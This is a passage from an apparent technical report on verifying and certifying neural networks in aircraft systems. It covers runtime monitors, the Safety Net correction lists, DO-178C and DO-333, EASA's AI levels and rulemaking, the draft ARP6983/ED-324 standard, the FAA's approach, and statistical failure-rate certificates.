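Boeing tested a different kind of network on a full-size aircraft, a Cessna Caravan, in Washington State in 2021. Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, describe how the network plans a route around another aircraft as 20 waypoints, 20 seconds apart. It avoided the conflict and returned to its route in 98 percent of over 10,000 simulated encounters. They consider a 2 percent failure rate too high for a system without a safety layer, and they leave the flight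 data for a separate paper.

In 2023, Cofer presented a collision avoidance demonstration in which a network and a conventional backup planner each propose a route. Because the network proposes a whole route, a monitor can check it before the aircraft turns. The system predicts the aircraft's path on each route and the intruder's path, assesses the separation, and selects a route. The tests included a deliberately defective network and a moving weather cell. Formal verification helped show the need for a backup. The verifier Marabou had found that a Boeing avoidance network did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

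*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a planned flight test in which a neural network would fly a full-size aircraft in formation with another. Separate functions would prevent collisions and enforce a geofence, and a safety pilot could take control at any time. The paper analyses the design's hazards and reports no flights.

### Safety Nets: a list of every wrong answer

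An input monitor can provide a proof if it has a complete list of the network's wrong answers. In 2026, Christensen and colleagues proposed such a monitor, called the Safety Net, for HCAS and VCAS, the simplified turn and climb advisers. They checked every grid point, and the Safety Net stores the correct advisory for each point where a network disagrees with the original policy. In operation, the system rounds its measurements to the nearest grid point, looks for a stored correction, and uses the network's answer only if there is none.

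The combined system therefore agrees with the original policy at every grid point, however poor the network is, but a worse network needs a longer list of corrections.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Network correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

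Both systems would fit on a flight management computer with 512 megabytes of memory. An answer takes less than a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation processor, and ACAS X needs one about every second.

The saving in memory is much less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 gigabytes that a table-based ACAS X would need, but HCAS and VCAS are far smaller systems. Since a Safety Net outputs only one advisory per grid point, a plain list with one byte per point could replace it. The list would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, in each case less than half the size of the corresponding Safety Net. A more compact format could shrink the VCAS Safety Net to an estimated 20 MiB, but packing two advisories into each byte would shrink the plain list to about 17 MiB.

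The method might do better at full scale. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full range of ACAS Xu conditions would need about 1.2 billion grid points for each part of the system. If the system again had 40 parts and the networks were still wrong at 0.35 percent of the points, the corrections would take about 3.5 gigabytes at 21 bytes each. That is far less than the 48 gigabytes a plain list would need, but about seven times what the flight management computer can hold.

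The guarantee has two further limits:

- **Rounding.** HCAS has 41 grid values for each angle. If they are evenly spaced, they lie 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift the intruder's direction by up to 4.5 degrees. At 20,000 feet, this moves its apparent position by almost 1,600 feet.
- **Lost scores.** The networks learn only which advisory is best, because this makes them more accurate. Without the scores, the system can't average over several possible intruder positions, as ACAS Xu does.

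The earlier design that compared network and table box by box avoids the rounding problem. Christensen and colleagues' guarantee does not cover the space between grid points, which they leave to future work.

### When no fallback is safe

ASTM counts a situation as covered only if a monitor can detect misbehaviour in it and a recovery function can deal with it. Detection does not help if the recovery function has no safe action left. In most of the failed encounters in Boeing's simulations, the aircraft started so close to the intruder that Osipychev and colleagues presume a conflict was inevitable. If they are right, a safety layer that took over at that point could not have prevented the conflict either. It would have to act earlier, or the aircraft would have to detect the intruder from further away.

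The safe action can also change within seconds. During take-off, an aircraft at 70 metres per second that brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs over 800 metres to stop. With 600 metres of runway left, it can no longer brake safely, and its only option may be to continue the take-off. A monitor can always respond by stopping the aircraft during taxiing, but doing so here would cause an accident.

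A state monitor cannot detect that a wildfire detector has missed a fire. The aircraft stays at the right height and speed, inside its geofence, and the missing alarm looks the same as a correct report that there is no fire. To recognise the mistake, the monitor would have to detect the fire itself, which is the detector's task.

An input monitor could flag images unlike the training data, or a second detector could look for fires by another method. Either might catch some fires that the network misses, but the monitor would not flag a missed fire in an image that resembles the training data, and both detectors could miss a faint fire. The system also has to respond to flagged images. If the aircraft examines ten suspicious patches a minute and the monitor flags 1 percent of them, treating each flag as an alarm adds six false alarms an hour. Sending the flagged images to a person avoids those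 alarms, but the person may have to recognise a fire smaller than one pixel.

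## What certification bodies require

Regulators judge airborne software largely by its development process. The standard they use, DO-178C, requires evidence tracing each requirement to the code that fulfils it, which developers cannot provide for a trained network. EASA, the FAA and a joint standards committee are working on ways to replace the missing evidence, but their guidance does not yet cover the most safety-critical functions.

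### Requirements that lead to no line of code

Under DO-178C, developers refine each requirement until it is detailed enough to program from, then link it to the lines of code that implement it. They check these links in both directions to find requirements that haven't been implemented and extra code that may do something nobody asked for.

Suppose a collision adviser must never report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close ahead and approaching. In a conventional adviser, a reviewer can read the comparison in the code that enforces this rule. A neural network with 13,000 parameters may obey the rule, but no particular group of weights enforces it. The developer can point to the loop that multiplies weights by inputs, but the same loop would also run a network that breaks the rule.

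Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, set up a joint committee on this problem in 2019. The committee first produced a statement of concerns, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), which sets out what a new standard would need to cover. Its later presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), sums up the gap in three points: the design comes from data instead of written knowledge, people can't directly understand it, and its details don't trace back to the function's purpose.

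*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports the statement's conclusion that traditional methods don't provide enough confidence on their own. One such method is measuring structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests run.

The size of the gap depends on the design assurance level. DO-178C has 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. Developers must trace requirements to source code and measure structural coverage at level C and above, but not at level D, so a trained network causes much less trouble at level D.

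### What DO-333 accepts as proof

Regulators already accept formal proofs about conventional software. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, allows a developer to replace some reviews and tests with proofs, as long as the method is sound and the developer justifies every assumption. Some testing on the aircraft's own computer is still required.

A developer who wants proofs to replace structural coverage must also show that the requirements are complete, meaning that they specify the required output for every input condition. Most neural network properties don't meet this standard. The first ACAS Xu property limits only one of the five scores, and only in a small part of the input space. The wildfire intensity property compares scores with each other without specifying their values.

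HCAS and VCAS, the simplified collision advisers, come closer to having a complete set of requirements because their original score tables give a correct advisory for every grid point. A developer could treat such a table as complete, provided that the system never uses inputs between the points. For a camera network, a complete set would have to specify the right answer for every possible image.

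Proofs about a camera network can add to the evidence under DO-333's general approach, but they can't replace the whole chain from requirement to code.

### EASA's levels

EASA classifies AI by how it shares work with people. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, lists four levels:

- **Level 0:** AI gathers or analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision.
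- **Level 1:** AI helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide.
- **Level 2:** AI makes decisions or takes actions automatically while a person oversees it.
- **Level 3:** AI operates with little or no human intervention at the time.

The bearing estimator, which advises maintenance staff, would probably be Level 1. An automatic taxiing system would be Level 2 if a pilot supervised it and Level 3 if nobody did.

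These levels are separate from design assurance levels, so a Level 1 network that shows landing guidance to a pilot may still need the most rigorous development.

EASA also limits how critical a network's function can be. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote its position that it will initially accept only applications with no learned components at design assurance level A or B. The network must also be trained by offline supervised learning, which uses labelled examples before the network enters service. A developer can't assume a lower level merely because the network is part of a larger system. If a runtime monitor is supposed to justify a lower level, the aircraft's safety assessment has to show that it does.

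### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. Requirements become more detailed down the left side, and tests check larger and larger parts of the system up the right side. EASA's process for learned components adds a second V, which makes a W. The idea came from a 2020 project between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss developer of vision systems for aircraft, according to a Daedalean press release that AVweb published as *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021).

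For a runway detector, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The developer specifies what the detector must do, in which conditions and how accurately.
2. The team collects and labels images, checks their quality and divides them into training, validation and test sets.
3. It trains the network and uses the validation images to choose between versions.
4. It verifies the chosen network, including on test images that played no part in training or selection.
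5. It converts the network into a program for the aircraft and documents every change.
6. It verifies that program on the aircraft's computer and then as part of the complete system.

Formal verification can contribute at steps 4 and 6. EASA's objective LM-06 requires the applicant to show that the conversion between these steps doesn't degrade the model's behaviour. A later change of aircraft computer also calls for an analysis of which evidence the developer has to renew.

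### What each kind of evidence can establish

EASA doesn't require a formal proof for these objectives. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that formal methods, runtime monitors and automatic generation of test data "are being explored as acceptable means of compliance". An applicant can offer a proof, but has to agree with EASA on how it counts toward compliance.

The case studies suggest roughly the following division of labour. A dash means that the method contributes little or nothing.

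| Applicant must show that | Proof | Testing | Statistical bound | Process record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data are correct, complete and representative | – | Checks on labels | Estimated error rate of labels | Main evidence |
| The model is accurate enough | – | Main evidence | Confidence in the measured accuracy | Shows that test data stayed separate |
| Accuracy carries over to new inputs | Only for properties proved over a whole region | Supplies the measurements | Main evidence | Shows how the data were collected |
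| Small input changes have small effects | Main evidence, around chosen inputs | Can find violations | Estimated share of stable inputs | – |
| The model copes with adverse conditions | Where a formula describes the condition | Main evidence elsewhere | Failure rate in each condition | Lists the conditions considered |
| Conversion preserves behaviour | Limit on rounding error | Comparison of outputs | – | Lists every change |
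| People can understand the results | – | Trials with users | – | Explains the design |

Formal proof helps most with the stability requirement and does not help with several others in the table, so even a developer with a perfect verifier would still have to complete most of the certification process.

Stability evidence also depends on the data objectives, because a reviewer needs reason to believe that the inputs chosen for the proofs represent the design domain. If the image collection is flawed, the proofs are weaker evidence.

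### What a generalisation bound looks like

Objective LM-04 asks for a numerical limit on how much worse a model could perform on new inputs than on the inputs already measured. Elementary statistics supplies one. If a fixed model makes errors on a fraction e of n independent test examples, then with confidence 1 − δ its true error rate is at most

e + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

Testing a detector with 95 percent confidence and a margin of one percentage point takes about 15,000 images. If the detector fails on 2 percent of them, we can be 95 percent confident that its true failure rate is at most 3 percent.

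The formula assumes that the test examples had no influence on the model. A bound based on training examples, which did influence it, must hold for every model that training could have produced. If there are H possible models, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(H/δ). A network with 13,000 parameters of 32 bits each has up to 2^416,000 possible versions, so the same one-point margin requires 1.4 billion training examples. Statisticians have tighter methods, but this difference is why keeping test data separate is so valuable.

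The same correction applies if a team tests many versions on one test set, because one version may score well by luck. After a hundred versions, the team needs about 38,000 examples for the same margin.

The bound is also an average, so if fog is rare in the data, a landing detector can meet the bound and still fail in most foggy conditions.

EASA's MLEAP research project looked for practical ways to meet this objective. It also covered data completeness and model robustness. EASA intended the results to help complete the guidance on acceptable evidence.

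### From guidance to regulation

EASA's main guidance is issue 2 of its AI concept paper, published in March 2024, which covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. EASA describes the paper's objectives as a first usable set, not definitive guidance, and warns that following them doesn't guarantee approval. They can still matter to a project because EASA can refer to them in a Certification Review Item, which records how an applicant will deal with an unusual certification question.

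EASA follows a longer procedure for binding rules. It first publishes a Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) and collects comments. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, which proposes general specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses.

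NPA 2025-07 is a general framework. A second proposal will apply it to particular areas of aviation, and Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA would publish it in 2026. EASA's yearly programme, the *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026), lists two further AI consultations, one in the first quarter and one in the fourth. The first seems to be late, since NPA 2026-01, listed in EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*, is dated 28 April and concerns aerodromes, and in September AVweb still described the second AI proposal as a future step.

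Meanwhile, the guidance has moved ahead of the rules. In June 2026, EASA released a draft of issue 3 for comment until 12 August. The draft adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules or knowledge instead of learned weights (EASA, 2026).

| Document | What it covers | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, issue 2 | Machine learning at Levels 1 and 2 | Published March 2024 as guidance |
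| NPA 2025-07 | General specifications for Levels 1 and 2 | Proposed; responses to comments pending in September 2026 |
| Concept paper, proposed issue 3 | Adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Draft; comments closed in August 2026 |
| Second rule proposal | Applies the general rules to areas of aviation | Still to come in September 2026 |

Several networks in the verification literature, such as the spacecraft docking controller and Boeing's route planner, use reinforcement learning. Verifiers can handle such networks, but evidence about how they were developed is harder to provide. A network that learns by trial and error in a simulator has no fixed set of labelled examples to inspect, so the developer would have to provide evidence about the simulator and the reward instead.

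EASA began working on individual approvals before the rules were final. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first approvals by the end of 2025. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* cites Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, as saying that an AI system for detecting other aircraft might be certified early in 2026. It is unclear whether either forecast came true.

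### The draft joint standard

The committee that wrote the statement of concerns is also writing the standard meant to fill the gap, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. If both regulators accept it, a manufacturer could follow one process for Europe and the United States, as it does with DO-178C.

Its central concept is the machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need. The developer has to provide assurance for the constituent as a whole. For the wildfire detector, a constituent might include the network that cuts out suspicious areas, the software that aligns the two frames, the network that scores them and the alarm threshold. The veriFIRE proofs concern only the scoring network.

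The constituent also links the model to existing standards. Engineers carry out the usual aircraft safety assessment at the levels above it. At the levels below, they use DO-178C for the software that runs the model and an equivalent standard for hardware. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the developer must check in the integrated system that the model's performance is preserved after the move to the aircraft, because tests of individual software items can't establish this.

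The first issue has a narrow scope:

- It covers supervised learning only.
- The model must not change after deployment.
- The highest permitted assurance level is C, or its equivalent for air traffic systems on the ground.
- Information security and human factors are outside its scope.

If the safety assessment assigns a level above C, the developer can't use the standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. The bearing estimator could probably be assigned level C or lower, but a network that is an aircraft's only landing guidance almost certainly could not.

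Publication of the standard has been delayed. In August 2025, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development that month. The working group's undated page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Documents with supporting information and example applications are due in June 2027, along with an analysis of what reinforcement learning would require.

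This delay also affects EASA's rules, because the agency wanted the standard in time to support them. To recognise the standard, EASA also requires it to cover both aircraft and air traffic systems, deal with the whole development of a model, and reflect practice from a wide range of projects.

The FAA objects instead that the draft focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished product.

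### The FAA's case-by-case route

The FAA has chosen to learn from individual applications before it writes general rules. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance recommends staying within existing procedures where they work and starting with less critical functions. It also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. The first approvals will be for learned AI only.

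When existing rules don't settle a question, the FAA and the applicant can agree on an answer in an issue paper. Collins Aerospace did this for a network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe the steps:

1. Collins chose a function at level D, because the pilot can ignore a bad recommendation.
2. It sent the FAA a paper describing the network, the conditions for its use, the training data and the test results.
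3. The two sides agreed on what evidence would show compliance.
4. The FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, which applies to several of its equipment standards.

An approved issue paper settles how the applicant can show compliance, but it is not an approval of the finished equipment. It is unclear whether the altitude network has entered service.

The case is encouraging for simple advisory functions but provides little evidence about harder ones. At level D, DO-178C doesn't require the trace to source code that developers can't produce for a network. The network also replaces a slow conventional algorithm, so Collins could presumably calculate the expected answer for any input, as with the ACAS Xu score table. A developer of a runway detector has no such reference to check the network against.

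The FAA has told industry which characteristics of a trained model it wants to see evidence for. A verifier could help with some of them:

| Characteristic | What it describes | What a verifier could add |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected ones in the data | Little |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside and outside the design domain | Limits on outputs over a stated region |
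| Expected error | Average error in use | Little |
| Level of confidence | Statistical quality of the outputs | Little |
| Sensitivity | Change in output when an input changes | A guaranteed limit around an input or over a region |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Little |

Sensitivity is the clearest opening for formal methods, because tests can miss a sharp change between the sampled inputs.

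The FAA uses "unintended behaviour" to mean outputs outside the operational design domain, which is narrower than the usual meaning. If a collision adviser gives absurd advice in one small region inside its domain, the FAA's definitions would count this as intended behaviour, and it would have to be caught by measuring precision and expected error. Both can look excellent when the region is small, so an applicant would benefit from defining separate worst-case requirements.

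The FAA wants evidence about the finished product, which suits formal verification quite well because a proof concerns a specific set of weights, no matter how the developer obtained them. An applicant could therefore use one proof in both Europe and the United States, even if the two regulators asked for different process records.

A US research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), gives a less optimistic view of existing procedures than the roadmap does. It reviews verification methods, including runtime assurance, and calls for new standards and certification processes specific to AI. The research ended in September 2024, before the latest verifier results and the most recent drafts of the joint standard.

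### Could a network reach level A?

A developer who wanted approval at level A would need a different kind of argument, since neither EASA's initial policy nor the draft standard allows it. One candidate is the Overarching Properties, a framework that researchers and regulators developed as an alternative to following detailed standards objective by objective. It asks the developer to establish three things about a system:

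- **Intent:** the defined behaviour is what the users and the aircraft actually need.
- **Correctness:** the system behaves as defined in all foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** anything in the system that the definition doesn't call for has no unacceptable effect.

Suppose a camera system must confirm that an aircraft is aligned with the runway. For intent, the developer might define "aligned" as within 3 metres of the centreline and 2 degrees of its direction, and show that a landing within these limits is safe. For correctness, the installed system must never report an aircraft as aligned when it isn't, in any weather and light it is meant to handle. Innocuity would cover hidden behaviour, such as a response to an unusual pattern of lights.

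This removes the need to trace each requirement to a line of code, which is its main attraction for neural networks. Correctness is no easier to establish, because the developer of a camera network still has to account for all the images that could occur.

The argument is more plausible if it covers the whole system. The system could reject any visual estimate that differs too much from the reading of an independent position sensor, so a false "aligned" report would require both to be wrong at once. The developer could then prove properties of the comparison and use conventional evidence to support the sensor's independence. But if that sensor is accurate enough for level A by itself, the aircraft may not need the network.

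### The case for statistical certificates

A statistical certificate gives an upper bound, at a given confidence level, on the share of inputs on which a network fails. Levy and Perl prefer this approach to formal verification. It works for networks of any size and can cover fog or glare without a formula for either, as long as the test data include them.

It also produces the kind of number that aircraft safety assessments use. The FAA's guidance for large aeroplanes links the severity of a failure to how often it may occur. To show a rate of r per hour with 95 percent confidence, an applicant needs about 3/r independent hours without a failure:

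| Severity | Permitted rate per flight hour | Hours without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion (340,000 years) |

A large fleet could complete the testing in the first row, but the testing in the last row is possible only in simulation. A thousand computers running a hundred times faster than real time would need about three and a half years, and the result would measure the failure rate only in the simulator. Regulators also don't normally accept a measured failure rate in place of development evidence for conventional software, so an applicant would have to explain why a neural network should be treated differently.

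Opponents reply that these certificates describe average behaviour, while accidents happen in particular situations. Suppose a collision adviser gives bad advice in one second out of 10,000. If the bad seconds were spread out at random, they would rarely matter because the next piece of advice would correct each one. But an aircraft moves smoothly through the input space, so it may stay in a bad region for ten seconds at a time. It would then receive ten seconds of continuous bad advice about once every 28 hours of operation. The failure rate is the same in both cases, but only the ten-second failures are likely to cause a collision.

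The developer could reduce this problem by counting each whole encounter as one test case. That captures runs of bad advice, but it still doesn't reveal a rare type of encounter in which the adviser always fails. A proof would reveal or exclude such a type, but only if someone had written a property that covers it.

The two approaches can support each other when a network has few inputs. Suppose a verifier proves a property over a region R, and 10,000 independently recorded inputs all fall inside it. With 95 percent confidence, at most 0.03 percent of future inputs under the same conditions will fall outside R, so the property fails for at most that share. Testing the network directly on the same inputs would give the same figure, but with the combined approach the developer doesn't need to know the correct answer for any recorded input, and the aircraft can detect in flight when an input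 leaves R and switch to a fallback.

This combination fails at the first step for a neural network that processes camera images, because nearly every new image would fall outside the regions covered by the proofs. Statistical certificates are therefore most useful for such networks, which are also the ones where the objection about worst cases is hardest to answer.

### Who asks for proofs about a fire detector?

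Most of these requirements exist to protect the aircraft and the people around it. A wildfire detector that only sends an alarm to an operator can miss every fire without affecting the flight. This suggests assurance level E, for which DO-178C has no objectives. The installed equipment still must not overload the electrical supply, disturb the navigation system or come loose in flight.

If the alarm controls the aircraft, the safety assessment must include the detector or a separate function that limits where the aircraft can go. For example, if a drone automatically turned towards a suspected fire, a false alarm could lead it into other traffic or beyond its permitted area.

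EASA's concept paper applies to safety-related and environment-related uses. The environmental use case in issue 2 is about estimating engine thrust and emissions, not wildfire detection. The regulation that defines EASA's powers excludes state firefighting flights by default, although a country can choose to apply the European rules to them.

The AI Act could also apply because its list of high-risk uses includes systems that dispatch firefighters or set priorities for dispatching them. This could cover a detector that sends out crews automatically, but may not cover one that only alerts an operator. Providers of systems in this category generally assess their own compliance, so an outside examiner wouldn't necessarily check the detector's performance. It is unclear whether any aviation regulator checks how well such a detector finds fires.

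In the veriFIRE project, the documented demand for verification comes from customers, whose wishes led to the intensity property. A customer can write such a property into a contract without waiting for EASA or the joint committee, and can ask for more than an aviation regulator would.

Such a contract would have to require something more precise than "formally verified". It could list the backgrounds, the range of fire intensities and the amounts of sensor blur, and require the alarm to stay on under all of these conditions. It would also have to specify what happens to unresolved queries. The client would also need to see the minimum fire intensity used in the queries, which Refaeli and colleagues keep confidential.
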